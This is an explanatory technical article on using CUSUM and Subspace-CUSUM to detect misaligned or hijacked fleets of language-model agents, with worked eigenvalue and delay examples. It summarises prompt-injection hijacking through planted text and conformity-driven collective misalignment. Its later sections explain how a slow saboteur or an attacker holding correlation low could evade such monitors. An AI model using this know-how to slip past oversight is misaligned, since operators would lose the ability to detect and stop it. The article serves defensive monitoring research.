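# Can CUSUM Monitoring of Principal Subspaces Detect a Misaligned or Hijacked Fleet of AI Agents in Time?

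## What does it mean to watch the covariance of a fleet of agents?

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a statistical rule for detecting a change in a stream of data. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change, resets that total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm once it reaches a threshold. E. S. Page published the rule in 1954. A newer version, Subspace-CUSUM, applies it to the few directions in which many measurements vary together, and statisticians have tried it on simulated and real drone swarms. Software agents built on language models pose a similar monitoring problem. One operator may run hundreds of them at once, and would want to know quickly if they had begun pursuing their own goals or come under an outsider's control.

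### Fleets and how they go wrong

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AI agents as systems that make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on their environment, for example by creating files or delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight. A fleet is a set of such agents that one operator runs at the same time. The agents are often copies of one model and therefore share its weaknesses.

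A misaligned agent pursues ends its operator did not intend, without outside interference. The cause may be its training, badly written instructions, or what it picks up from other agents. A hijacked agent follows an outsider's instructions, usually delivered through text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes attackers who hide instructions in an email, file or website that the agent will read during a legitimate task. This works because current agents take in trusted instructions and outside data as a single input. CAISI tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Attacks written for that model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest attack in the existing test suite, and they also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't designed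 for. Although the model is now old, this transfer matters for a fleet because one planted text may hijack many copies at about the same time.

An operator facing a hijack looks for the planted text and blocks it, while misalignment may require a different model. The kind of statistical monitor discussed here cannot distinguish between the two because it detects only a change in the agents' joint behavior.

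### Why testing one agent at a time is not enough

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, put 50 copies of a language model into a group and gave them a two-sided question, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. At each step one agent, picked at random, read a list of the others' positions and replied with the position it wanted to support. No agent remembered earlier rounds. Across nine models and 100 questions, the chance of choosing the first position almost always followed one curve:

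P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 to 1, h is the model's own bias, and β is how strongly it follows the majority. If β exceeds 1 and the bias is small enough, a group that starts on the side its members would not choose by themselves can stay there for a very long time. These conditions held for more than 60% of the questions with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. Planted agents that never changed their answer could permanently change a group's majority opinion, even if the experimenters later removed them. In some cases, it was enough for less than 10% of the group to be planted agents.

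The agents had no memory and their weights never changed, so testing each one alone would have found no difference from before the group tipped. In a related finding, *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) reports that harmful group behaviour often survived the removal of any single message, because other messages carried redundant information.

De Marzo and colleagues measured opinions stated in one-line replies, which are very different from office work done by agents. The groups that tipped also changed their average answer, so simply counting answers would have detected them. The experiment gives good reason to watch the whole fleet, but it doesn't yet show that monitoring covariance is necessary. Covariance is needed when every agent's own average and spread stay the same and only the relation between agents changes.

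### What goes into the stream

At each time step the monitor receives a measurement vector, an ordered list of k numbers about the fleet. Successive vectors make up the stream. An operator can form the vector in two ways.

One way is to record a number for each agent, so that k equals the size of the fleet. An alarm can then be traced to the agents that moved together. We can also record several numbers per agent. In *Multi-Rank Subspace Change-Point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2025) recorded two position coordinates and two velocity components for each of 100 simulated agents, or 400 numbers per frame. Recording by agent requires a stable set of agents, which working fleets rarely have because agents start and finish all day.

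The other way is to pool features over the whole fleet, such as total tool calls in the last minute (a tool call is an agent's request to outside software), the share of messages that go to other agents, and the number of failed logins. Then k is the number of features, whatever the size of the fleet, and turnover has little effect. But the operator can no longer tell which agents are involved. The covariance also has a different meaning, because it now measures how features rise and fall together. It could show, for example, that file reads and outgoing traffic have started to rise together when they used to be unrelated.

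### From variance to the principal subspace

The variance of a measurement is the average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two measurements is the average product of their distances from their means, and it is positive if both tend to be high at the same moments. A covariance matrix is the table of all of these, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere. For two agents whose scores each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, it looks like this:

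| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1 |

The sum of the two scores, scaled as (A + B)/√2 so that the squared weights add to 1, has variance 1.5. The difference, (A − B)/√2, has variance 0.5. These combinations correspond to the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are the *eigenvectors* of the matrix because multiplying by the matrix scales them without turning them. For example, (1, 1) becomes (1.5, 1.5). The scale factors, 1.5 and 0.5, are the *eigenvalues*, and each equals the variance along its direction. They add up to 2, the sum of the diagonal entries. So if each agent's variance stays fixed, variance can rise along one direction only if it falls along the other.

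With hundreds of measurements there are hundreds of eigenvectors, but usually only a few have large eigenvalues. The principal subspace is the span of those few, meaning everything one can build by mixing them. Xie, Xie and Moustakides (2018), in *Sequential Subspace Changepoint Detection*, work with the simplest version, a spiked covariance model with one spike:

Σ = σ²I + θuuᵀ

The term σ²I is noise with variance σ² in every direction, and θ is the extra variance along a single direction u. The signal strength is the ratio ρ = θ/σ².

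### Twenty agents, one score a minute

Suppose a monitor receives one activity score per minute from each of 20 agents, such as its number of tool calls, standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. At first the agents work independently, so the covariances between agents are all zero and all 20 eigenvalues of the covariance matrix equal 1.

At some unknown minute, a common influence begins to affect the agents. It might be a planted instruction that makes them respond to a shared signal, or a habit they have begun to copy from one another. Every pairwise correlation rises to r = 1/19, about 0.053. Each minute, the influence moves all the agents' scores in the same direction, up in some minutes and down in others, typically by 0.23 standard deviations. Each agent's own variation shrinks just enough to keep its total variance at 1.

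| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of each agent | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of each agent | 1 | 1 |
| Expected fleet average | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation of each pair | 0 | 0.053 |
| Top eigenvalue, 1 + 19r | 1 | 2 |
| Each of the other 19 eigenvalues, 1 − r | 1 | 0.947 |

Nothing in any single agent's record has changed. A pair of agents gives little away either: a correlation of 0.053 reaches twice its standard error only after some 1,440 minutes, a full day. But there are 190 pairs, all shifted in the same direction, and the top eigenvalue gathers them into one number that doubles. If one rounds the other eigenvalues to 1, this is a spike of strength ρ = 1. (All of these are properties of the true matrix. An operator has only estimates from finite data.)

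In this example, a chart of how widely the fleet average swings would also catch the change, because the average's variance rises from 0.05 to 0.10 while its expected value stays at zero. This works only because the influence pushes all agents the same way. Suppose it instead pushes ten agents up whenever it pushes the other ten down, as happens if half of them start handing work to the other half. The top eigenvalue is again 2, but the variance of the fleet average falls slightly to 0.047, and the chart misses the change. An operator does not know in advance which agents will move with which, but can read this from the top eigenvector, estimated from the data. This is the main reason to watch covariance as well as averages. The ordinary charts should stay in place, because a steady rise in every agent's tool calls moves the averages and leaves the covariance unchanged.

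Mutual imitation alone can produce such a spike. In the conformity model of De Marzo and colleagues, let β be the strength of conformity and score opinions as +1 and −1. A large group with no bias and β below 1 then has a top eigenvalue of about 1/(1 − β). At β = 0.5, the top eigenvalue is about 2, even though conformity is too weak to lock the group into one opinion.

The least realistic assumption in the example is that the agents start out independent. Copies of one model draw on the same queue of work and stall in the same outages, so the covariance of an ordinary fleet has spikes even when nothing is wrong. Xie and colleagues deal with a known spike by projecting the data onto the directions at right angles to it and monitoring what is left. How much of a new influence remains after the projection depends on the angle between its direction and the old one. An influence at right angles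 keeps its full strength, one at 30 degrees keeps a quarter, and one along the old direction vanishes.

### False alarms and delay

The *change-point* is the unknown moment at which the distribution of the stream changes. In the example, this is the minute when the common influence begins. An alarm before that moment is a *false alarm*. The *average run length* (ARL, written γ) is the expected number of samples before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the *detection delay* (EDD) is the expected number of samples between the change-point and the alarm.

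Raising the CUSUM threshold lengthens both the ARL and the detection delay, so for a given detector an operator can shorten the delay only by accepting more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows this in one simulated run, where the mean of a stream rises at sample 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 samples after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change much sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at sample 112.

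Both quantities are measured in samples, so their length in hours depends on how often the monitor takes a reading. Sixty samples take two months at one reading a day, or one hour at one reading a minute, as in the 20-agent example. At one reading a minute, an ARL of 5,000, which Lee and colleagues used in most of their simulations, means a false alarm about every three and a half days, or two a week. That may be tolerable for one fleet, but an operator with 50 such fleets would face about 100 false alarms a week.

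### What a yes would require

For this kind of monitoring to expose a misaligned or hijacked fleet in time, four conditions have to hold together.

1. **The shift shows in the covariance of what the operator measures.** Agents that misbehave each on their own schedule leave the correlations at zero. Some coordination even reduces variation. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends screening prices and bids for suspiciously stable patterns, and a price that stops moving has less variance, whereas a detector built for spikes responds to more.

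2. **The alarm comes before the harm.** The detection delay, plus the time people need to understand the alarm and stop the agents, must be shorter than the time the agents need to do damage.

3. **False alarms stay few enough for people to act on each one.** The ARL is a promise about a fleet in which nothing changes. In a real fleet the work itself changes, and a new project or a software update may bring the agents into step for innocent reasons.

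4. **The agents do not move the baseline.** The baseline is the description of normal behaviour against which the monitor compares. It is fixed if the operator sets it once and adaptive if the monitor keeps re-estimating it from recent data. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated agents that learn from one another and found that a fixed baseline produced repeated alarms over legitimate learning. An adaptive baseline avoided most of those, but it also drifted along with a saboteur that changed its behaviour slowly enough.

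## How does CUSUM decide that a stream has changed, and how fast can it be?

Whether an alarm can come before the harm depends partly on how fast any detector can be. Statisticians worked out that limit decades ago for the easiest case, in which the operator knows exactly how the stream behaves before and after the change. Nobody running a fleet of AI agents knows that much, but the limit still gives them a lower bound on their detection delay, because a detector that must also learn what the change looks like will generally be slower.

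### Weighing a single reading

Let f₀ be the probability density of a measurement vector before the change-point, and f₁ the density afterwards. For a reading x, the ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) measures how much better the reading fits a changed stream than an unchanged one. A ratio of 3 favours a change, and a ratio of 1/3 is equally strong evidence against one. The logarithm of this ratio is the *log-likelihood ratio*, ℓ. If successive readings are independent, their ratios multiply, so their values of ℓ add.

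In the spiked covariance model with one spike, the readings follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero. The change raises the variance along the direction u from σ² to σ²(1 + ρ) and leaves it at σ² in every direction at right angles to u. The unchanged directions contribute the same factor to f₀ and f₁ and cancel out of the ratio. Only one number is left, y = uᵀx, the component of the reading along u. In the example of 20 agents, y is the sum of the standardised scores divided by √20. Dividing the two normal densities for y and taking the logarithm gives

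ℓ = ½ [ρ/(1 + ρ) · y²/σ² − log(1 + ρ)]

Xie and colleagues derive the same expression by inverting the full covariance matrix. In the example, where ρ = 1 and σ² = 1, the expression becomes ℓ = y²/4 − 0.347.

So a minute counts as evidence of a change if y is more than about 1.18 away from zero. That happens in about 24% of minutes before the change and 40% after it, so most minutes count against a change even in a changed fleet. The average still turns positive because a single minute can subtract at most 0.347 but can add any amount.

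The averages are easy to work out. Before the change, y² has mean 1 and ℓ has mean 0.25 − 0.347 = −0.097. After it, y² has mean 2 and ℓ has mean 0.5 − 0.347 = +0.153. For any ρ the two means are:

- before: ½ [ρ/(1 + ρ) − log(1 + ρ)], which is negative
- after: ½ [ρ − log(1 + ρ)], which is positive

Lee and colleagues show that several spikes can be handled by adding these terms. The mean of ℓ is negative before the change and positive after it even if the data aren't normally distributed. In an unchanged stream, the ratio f₁/f₀ has an average of exactly 1, and the average of a logarithm is never above the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). The mean of ℓ is therefore below log 1 = 0 whenever the two distributions differ. Swapping f₀ and f₁ in the argument shows that the mean is positive after the change.

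### The running total

CUSUM adds up these values with one extra rule:

S = max(0, previous S) + ℓ

The total, S, starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when S first reaches the threshold b. Here are eight invented readings from the 20-agent fleet. The change happens between minutes 3 and 4, and b is 2.

| Minute | y | ℓ | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
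| 3 | 0.6 | −0.26 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 5 | −0.9 | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| 6 | −2.4 | 1.09 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 0.08 | 1.49 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 0.65 | 2.14 |

At minute 2 the total restarts from zero instead of −0.31, and at minute 4 it restarts again. It then climbs, with one dip, and passes 2 at minute 8, five readings after the change. (The last five readings are somewhat larger than average for a changed fleet, which keeps the example short. A threshold of 2 would also be far too low in practice, with false alarms many times a day.)

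CUSUM restarts its sum because the operator doesn't know when the change began. S is the largest total that any run of readings ending now can produce. If the older readings add up to less than zero, they weaken the evidence for a change, so CUSUM drops them. Without restarts, the sum would stand at about −4,200 after a month of normal work. If a change then raised it by 0.153 a minute, it would take about 19 days to get back to zero. The time of the last restart is also a rough estimate of when the change happened, and in the table this estimate is correct.

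### What Page, Lorden and Moustakides established

Page meant his 1954 rule for industrial inspection. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025), he evaluated it by the average run length before a false alarm and the average time to an alarm when the change is present from the first reading. He did not show that the rule was optimal.

Proving this requires a single measure of delay, but the delay depends on when the change comes and on the readings before it. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, used the largest expected delay over every possible change-point and every possible history before it. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) calls this the "worst-worst-case" delay. Lorden considered all detectors whose ARL is at least γ and proved that, as γ grows, the smallest achievable worst-case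 delay approaches log γ divided by a measure of how different f₀ and f₁ are, and that CUSUM achieves it.

*Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) extends the result from the limit of large γ to every γ. If the operator sets CUSUM's threshold so that its ARL is exactly γ, no detector with an ARL of at least γ has a smaller worst-case delay.

For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the total at zero or below when the change arrives. Its worst-case delay is therefore the same as the delay when the change is there from the start, which is the second of Page's averages. If the total is at 1 instead, CUSUM detects the change about six minutes sooner in the running example. Simulations that ignore this can mislead. Xie and colleagues warn that a rival method can seem to beat the exact CUSUM if the simulated change comes at an arbitrary later time.

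Moshe Pollak proposed a less pessimistic measure than Lorden's in 1985. It averages the delay over the histories in which no alarm has yet sounded and takes the worst case only over the change-point. Moustakides (2008) points out in *Sequential Change Detection Revisited* that this assumes the moment of change is independent of the readings so far, whereas Lorden's measure allows it to depend on them. Lorden's measure seems the better choice for a hijack, since an attacker who can see the fleet's activity may wait for a quiet moment. Both measures give the same leading term for the delay.

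### Why the delay is log γ over the divergence

The measure of difference in Lorden's result is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, written I here. It is the average log-likelihood ratio after the change:

I = average of log [f₁(x)/f₀(x)] when x comes from f₁

The quantity I is zero only if the two distributions are the same. It also depends on their order. In the running example, I is 0.153, but swapping the before and after distributions gives 0.097. For CUSUM, I is the average amount ℓ adds to the total per reading after the change.

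The log γ comes from the false alarms. In an unchanged stream, the likelihood ratio of a run of readings has an expected value of 1 however long the run is. The chance that it ever reaches eᵇ is therefore at most 1 in eᵇ. Each restart of CUSUM is a new attempt to reach the threshold, so on average at least eᵇ attempts, and at least as many readings, pass before a false alarm. Setting b = log γ is enough to guarantee an ARL of γ. After the change the total has to climb that height at an average rate of I per reading:

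EDD ≈ log γ / I

No other rule can detect a change much faster. A rule that usually raised the alarm sooner would be reacting to runs of readings whose likelihood ratio is well below γ. Such runs occur by chance in an unchanged stream often enough to push the ARL below γ.

For one spike, I = ½ [ρ − log(1 + ρ)], and the delay becomes 2 log γ / [ρ − log(1 + ρ)], the form that Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2018), in *First-Order Optimal Sequential Subspace Change-Point Detection*, use as their benchmark. In the running example ρ = 1, so I = ½(1 − 0.693) = 0.153. With γ = 5,000, log γ is 8.52, and the delay comes to about 56 samples, or 56 minutes at one reading a minute. (This rounds the other 19 eigenvalues to 1. Using their true value after the change, 0.947, raises I to 0.167 and lowers the delay to 51.)

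The first-order delay depends on γ only through its logarithm, so reducing false alarms adds surprisingly little delay. If the operator with 50 fleets and 100 false alarms a week raised each fleet's ARL from 5,000 to 250,000, the total would fall to two a week, and the delay would grow only from 56 minutes to 81. The strength of the signal affects the delay far more. At ρ = 0.5, the delay is 180 minutes even at the original ARL.

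Taking readings more often speeds up detection only until successive readings start to repeat each other. If every second carried as much independent information as a minute does now, 56 minutes would become 56 seconds. In practice it doesn't, because an agent in the middle of a long task looks much the same from one second to the next, and one-second counts of tool calls are mostly zero.

### How far the formula is from simulated delays

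The figure of 56 is a first-order, or asymptotic, approximation, which means the ratio of the true delay to the formula's value approaches 1 as γ grows without limit. At an ARL of 5,000, the gap can still be large. Lee and colleagues simulated the exact CUSUM, which is given the spikes in advance, at that ARL. The table compares their delays for streams of 20 measurements with the formula's values.

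| Number of spikes | Strength of each (ρ) | Divergence I | log γ / I | Simulated delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.095 | 90.1 | 52.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.142 | 60.1 | 38.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.307 | 27.8 | 20.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.460 | 18.5 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.901 | 9.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.352 | 6.3 | 6.0 |

The formula is too high every time, and the error grows as the signal weakens. This is mainly because the guarantee that the ARL is at least eᵇ is very cautious. It is derived as if each attempt lasted a single reading, although attempts last longer than that on average. It also does not account for attempts ending once the total falls below zero, which makes reaching the threshold rarer than 1 in eᵇ. The ARL is more accurately eᵇ/K, where K is a constant that does not depend on b. When K is well below 1, as it is for weak signals, a threshold lower than log γ already gives the desired ARL.

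The restarts also shorten the delay. Soon after the change, a few unlucky readings may push the total below zero, and CUSUM then resets it to zero, which erases their effect. In a bound that Xie and colleagues adapt from a standard CUSUM result, b + e⁻ᵇ − 1 replaces the b in the simple formula. At any realistic threshold this is about b − 1, which saves six or seven readings in the running example. However, the total usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it, which adds a little to the delay.

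Three spikes of strength 0.5 have nearly the same divergence as the single spike in the running example. Scaling from that row suggests a true average delay of about 35 minutes, not 56. The usual approximation gives a standard deviation of around half an hour, so an operator can expect some alarms within ten minutes of the change and others after more than an hour.

### Compared with a Shewhart chart

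The older tool for detecting a change is the control chart that Walter Shewhart described in 1931. It compares each reading with fixed limits and raises an alarm when a reading falls outside them. It does not use earlier readings, so ten slightly odd readings in a row count for no more than one.

Suppose the operator in the running example put such a chart on y, again with an ARL of 5,000. The limits would have to be ±3.72, so that y falls outside them in one minute out of 5,000 when the fleet is normal. After the change, y falls outside them in 0.85% of minutes, so the alarm takes 117 minutes on average, over three times as long as CUSUM. With a spike of strength 8, CUSUM's advantage nearly disappears, since the chart takes about five minutes and CUSUM about three by the first-order formula.

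A Shewhart rule can also use a window of readings, for instance by comparing the top eigenvalue of the latest batch with a limit. Lee and colleagues tested a chart of this kind on streams of ten measurements. It took about 1,226 samples to detect two spikes of strength 0.5, compared with 52 for the exact CUSUM. At strength 2, the delays were 45 and 8. Only part of the gap is due to CUSUM's memory of earlier readings, since the exact CUSUM also uses the spikes' true directions, while the eigenvalue chart has to estimate them.

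A Shewhart limit is still easy to add, and it will catch a crude hijack that changes every agent's behavior at once. CUSUM is worth using when the shift is modest and persistent.

### What the optimality rests on

A fleet of AI agents is likely to violate all four assumptions of Moustakides' theorem: both distributions are known, the readings are independent, there is one abrupt and lasting change, and monitoring does not affect the data.

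*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls the assumption of single known distributions "extremely oversimplified" in practice. In the running example, a CUSUM tuned to ρ = 1 tends to climb only if the average of y² exceeds 1.39. If the real spike has strength 0.3, the average step is still negative, so the alarm depends on a chance run of large values. An error in the baseline can cause false alarms. If the normal variance along u is really 1.5 instead of 1, the total drifts upwards with nothing wrong and reaches a threshold of 8.5 within about five hours, instead of three and a half days or more. These calculations also assume that the direction u is known, whereas a real operator would have to estimate it.

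Independence here means that one minute's reading must not help to predict the next, though the agents may be correlated with one another within a reading. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe a 1998 result by the statistician Tze Leung Lai, who showed that CUSUM keeps its first-order optimality for dependent data if each ℓ takes account of the earlier readings and the average of ℓ converges to a positive constant. That requires a correct model of the dependence. An operator who treats dependent readings as independent loses the guarantee on false alarms.

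The change must also last long enough for the total to reach the threshold. If a planted instruction coordinates the agents for 20 minutes and then stops, the total rises by about 3 on average, well short of the threshold, and half an hour of ordinary work erases that rise. A change that builds up slowly takes longer to detect because the early readings contain hardly any evidence.

The last assumption is the most problematic for security. Lorden's worst case covers an attacker who picks the worst moment to start, but it assumes the readings follow f₁ from then on. An attacker who knows how the monitor works could keep the correlation between agents below 0.02, where the average step in the running example stays negative, and continue the attack for as long as they liked.

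## How does the detector work when the direction of change is unknown?

The exact CUSUM scores each reading by its component along u, the direction of the new spike. An operator watching for a hijack cannot know u beforehand, because it depends on which agents the planted text reaches and how they react. Subspace-CUSUM uses an estimate of u instead. The estimate takes time to collect and is never quite right, and this delay and error account for most of the performance gap between Subspace-CUSUM and the exact CUSUM.

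### From one spike to several

Early detectors monitored eigenvalues directly. *Sequential detection of low-rank changes using extreme eigenvalues* (2017) presents two procedures for detecting an unknown spiked covariance, based on the largest and the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix. In 2018, Xie and colleagues introduced Subspace-CUSUM for a single spike and compared it with a largest-eigenvalue chart in simulations (journal version 2020). They left the detector's theory to a separate 2018 paper on first-order optimality. Lee and colleagues extended the detector and the theory to several spikes in 2025 and revised their analysis in 2026.

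The extension could matter for a fleet. If a planted text makes some agents collect files and others send them out, and the two activities rise and fall separately, the covariance gains two spikes instead of one.

### How it scores a reading

The operator first chooses the number of directions d, the window w, a constant Δ called the drift, and the threshold b. The detector then treats each reading x in the same way:

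1. It waits for the next w readings and computes their sample covariance matrix, the average of xxᵀ over the window.
2. It finds the d eigenvectors of that matrix with the largest eigenvalues, û₁ to û_d. They span the estimated principal subspace.
3. It projects x onto this subspace and squares the length of the projection: Z = (û₁ᵀx)² + … + (û_dᵀx)².
4. It updates the running total: S = max(0, previous S) + Z − Δ.
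5. If S has reached b, it raises the alarm. By then, w more readings have come in since x, and they count towards the delay.

The window then moves forward by one reading and the cycle repeats.

For one spike, Subspace-CUSUM differs from the exact CUSUM in two ways. In the 20-agent example, the exact rule adds y² − 1.386 every minute, up to a constant factor, where y is the component along the true direction u. Subspace-CUSUM uses the component along the estimated direction û and subtracts Δ instead of 1.386. Its score can be computed without knowing the spike's strength, but choosing a good Δ requires a rough idea of that strength.

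When there are several spikes, the detector uses only the subspace that their eigenvectors span, because the squared length of a projection onto a subspace is the same whichever axes are chosen within it. Two spikes of nearly equal strength therefore cause no problem, even though their estimated eigenvectors may swap or mix from one window to the next.

### Why the window comes after the reading

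The detector scores each reading x against a direction estimated from later readings, so that the estimate does not depend on x. If x were inside its own window, the top eigenvector would lean towards x, and x would look more energetic than it is.

This effect is large. The average energy of a window's own readings along their top eigenvector û equals the top eigenvalue of their sample covariance matrix. By the random-matrix approximation that Xie and colleagues quote, this eigenvalue averages about 2.4 for 50 readings from 20 unconnected agents, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. Even the changed fleet in the running example has a true variance of only 2 along u. In an unchanged fleet, a reading x from outside the window has an average energy of exactly 1 along û, whatever direction û takes.

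The detector estimates the direction from the w readings that follow x, so it scores even the first changed reading along a direction estimated entirely from changed data. The operator has to wait w readings for each score. A window of earlier readings would also be independent of x, but for the first w readings after the change it would still contain data from before the change. The detector would then score changed readings along a direction that is partly or wholly noise.

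Lee and colleagues also show that the scores in an unchanged stream are independent of one another, even though neighbouring windows share almost all their data. This independence helps control false alarms, but the result assumes that the readings are normally distributed, independent and equally variable in every direction.

### How much of the change the estimate picks up

Let φ be the angle between the estimate û and the true direction u. For one spike, the average of Z after the change is

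σ²(1 + ρ cos²φ)

This is σ²(1 + ρ) when the estimate û is perfect, or 2 in the running example, and falls to σ², its value before the change, when û is at right angles to u. The detector therefore works better the closer û is to u.

How near it comes depends on the window. For long windows, the estimation error behaves like a small normally distributed vector at right angles to u, with an average squared length of (k − 1)(1 + ρ)/(wρ²). Each of the k − 1 directions at right angles to u adds its share. Putting this into the expression above gives the two averages that Xie and colleagues work with:

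- before the change: σ²
- after the change: σ²(1 + ρ)[1 − (k − 1)/(wρ)]

The second exceeds the first only if the window w is longer than (k − 1)(1 + ρ)/ρ² readings. For 20 agents, this bound is 19 × 2 = 38 readings at ρ = 1, 114 at ρ = 0.5, and 380 at ρ = 0.25, so halving the strength of a weak spike at least triples the window needed.

The minimum window length is less strict than the approximation implies. Since cos²φ is never negative, the true average after the change is above σ² for any window. The approximation gives a minimum because it drops every term after the first, which makes short windows look worse than they are. Lee and colleagues used windows well below the minimum in some simulations, and the detector still found the change, although slowly.

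Whether a larger fleet needs a longer window depends on how many of its agents the change affects. Adding unaffected agents raises k but leaves ρ unchanged, so the estimate gets worse. If the influence reaches every agent equally, ρ rises with fleet size. With 200 agents and the running example's pairwise correlation of 0.053, ρ is about 10 and the minimum window falls to about 21 readings.

When the monitor records data by agent, the set of agents must stay the same for the whole window. A window of 38 readings at one reading a minute lasts 38 minutes, which is longer than many agent tasks.

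With several spikes, the average of Z is dσ² before the change. After it, each spike contributes a term of the same form:

σ² × the sum over the spikes of (1 + ρᵢ)[1 − (k − d)/(wρᵢ)]

### Setting the drift and the threshold

The drift Δ must lie between the two averages, so that the total falls on average before the change and rises after it. An operator who doesn't know how strong a future spike will be can use the weakest strength worth detecting, ρ_min. Lee and colleagues suggest Δ = dσ²(1 + ρ_min/2), which is halfway between the average before the change and the average a perfect estimate would give afterwards. In the running example with ρ_min = 0.5, Δ is 1.25.

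They tested the choice of ρ_min on streams of ten measurements with three spikes of strength 1, readjusting the threshold each time to keep the ARL at 5,000. The delay was shortest when ρ_min was 1, the true value, and longer when it was set higher or lower. Setting ρ_min too high is in principle more dangerous than setting it too low, because Δ may then exceed the average after the change. If it does, the total will keep falling while the fleet misbehaves.

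No formula gives the threshold accurately enough to use. In practice one simulates an unchanged stream many times and adjusts b until false alarms come at the intended rate. For 20 measurements, two directions and a window of 50, Lee and colleagues arrived at b = 40.6 for an ARL of 5,000. (The total is now in units of squared length, so this isn't comparable with the thresholds of the exact CUSUM.)

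### The delay formula and the recommended window

Write A for the approximate average of Z after the change, divided by σ². If the operator chooses the best Δ for a given window, the approximate detection delay is

EDD ≈ 2 log γ / [A − d − d log(A/d)] + w

The first term is the time the total takes to reach the threshold, and the second is the wait for the window. With one spike and a perfect estimate, A would be 1 + ρ and the first term would be the delay of the exact CUSUM. A longer window brings A closer to that value but lengthens the wait.

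Xie and colleagues minimise this delay for one spike and large γ. Their recommended window is

w* = √(log γ) · √(2(k − 1)) / [ρ − log(1 + ρ)]

In the running example, √8.52 is 2.92, √38 is 6.16 and the denominator is 0.307, so w* is about 59. Because w* grows only as the square root of log γ, raising the ARL from 5,000 to 250,000 increases w* to 71.

One would expect the delay formula to be lowest at about 59 readings. It isn't. For the 20-agent example at an ARL of 5,000, it gives these values:

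| Window w | A | Time to climb | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.24 | 684 | 734 |
| 59 | 1.36 | 331 | 390 |
| 80 | 1.53 | 165 | 245 |
| 110 | 1.65 | 113 | 223 |
| 150 | 1.75 | 90 | 240 |

The delay is shortest, at 223 readings, with a window near 110, almost twice the recommended 59. The recommended window would raise the delay to 390 readings. It is too short because the recommendation keeps only the first correction for the error in û. With that correction alone, the error appears to add 58 readings to the delay at w = 59, but the full formula gives about 276.

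The recommended window of 59 is probably closer to the best length than 110 is, even though the formula that produced it is badly wrong at that length. Lee and colleagues simulated exactly this case, one spike of strength 1 spread evenly over 20 measurements, apparently with a window of 50. The average delay was 136 readings, while the formula gives 734 for that window. A window of 110 could hardly have done better than 136, because the exact CUSUM needs about 35 readings to climb even when it is given the true direction, and adding those to the window makes 145.

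The errors were smaller when Lee and colleagues used the recommended window on streams of ten measurements with two spikes, at an ARL of 100,000. Simulated delays were then 56% to 66% of the formula's values. They recommend using the theory to choose a window and simulation to set the threshold. Judging by the running example, it seems worth also simulating several windows around w* before picking one.

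### What first-order optimality is worth here

Xie and colleagues prove that if the window grows in the recommended way, the ratio of Subspace-CUSUM's delay to the exact CUSUM's approaches 1 as the ARL grows. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) finds the same square-root growth for a wider class of detectors that estimate the new distribution from a window.

The ratio of the two delays approaches 1 extremely slowly. At the recommended window, the wait and the estimation error each add about w* readings to the first-order delay, so Subspace-CUSUM's delay exceeds the exact CUSUM's by a fraction √(2(k − 1)/log γ). (The 2018 proof has half this excess, apparently because it counts only the wait.) With 20 agents, log γ would have to reach 3,800 before the excess fell to 10%, which means an ARL with about 1,650 digits. The difference in delay, measured in readings, also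 keeps growing as the ARL increases. Despite the theorem, Subspace-CUSUM is several times slower than the exact CUSUM at any ARL an operator would use.

The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) method estimates both the strength and the direction of the change afresh for every possible starting time. Xie and colleagues did not use it because it has no running total to update and needs ever more memory. Window-limited versions exist, but according to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, their window must be at least as long as the exact CUSUM's delay, while a window-limited CUSUM can use one that is negligible by comparison. That advantage also holds only for very large ARLs. In the running example, the recommended window is 59 readings, which is slightly longer than the first-order delay of 56.

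### The cost of unequal spikes

With several spikes of equal strength, the ratio of delays still approaches 1. If the strengths differ, it approaches a constant above 1, because Subspace-CUSUM adds up the energy in all d directions with equal weight. The exact CUSUM gives more weight to the stronger spikes. Lee and colleagues derive the constant:

K = [mean of ρ − mean of log(1 + ρ)] / [mean of ρ − log(1 + mean of ρ)]

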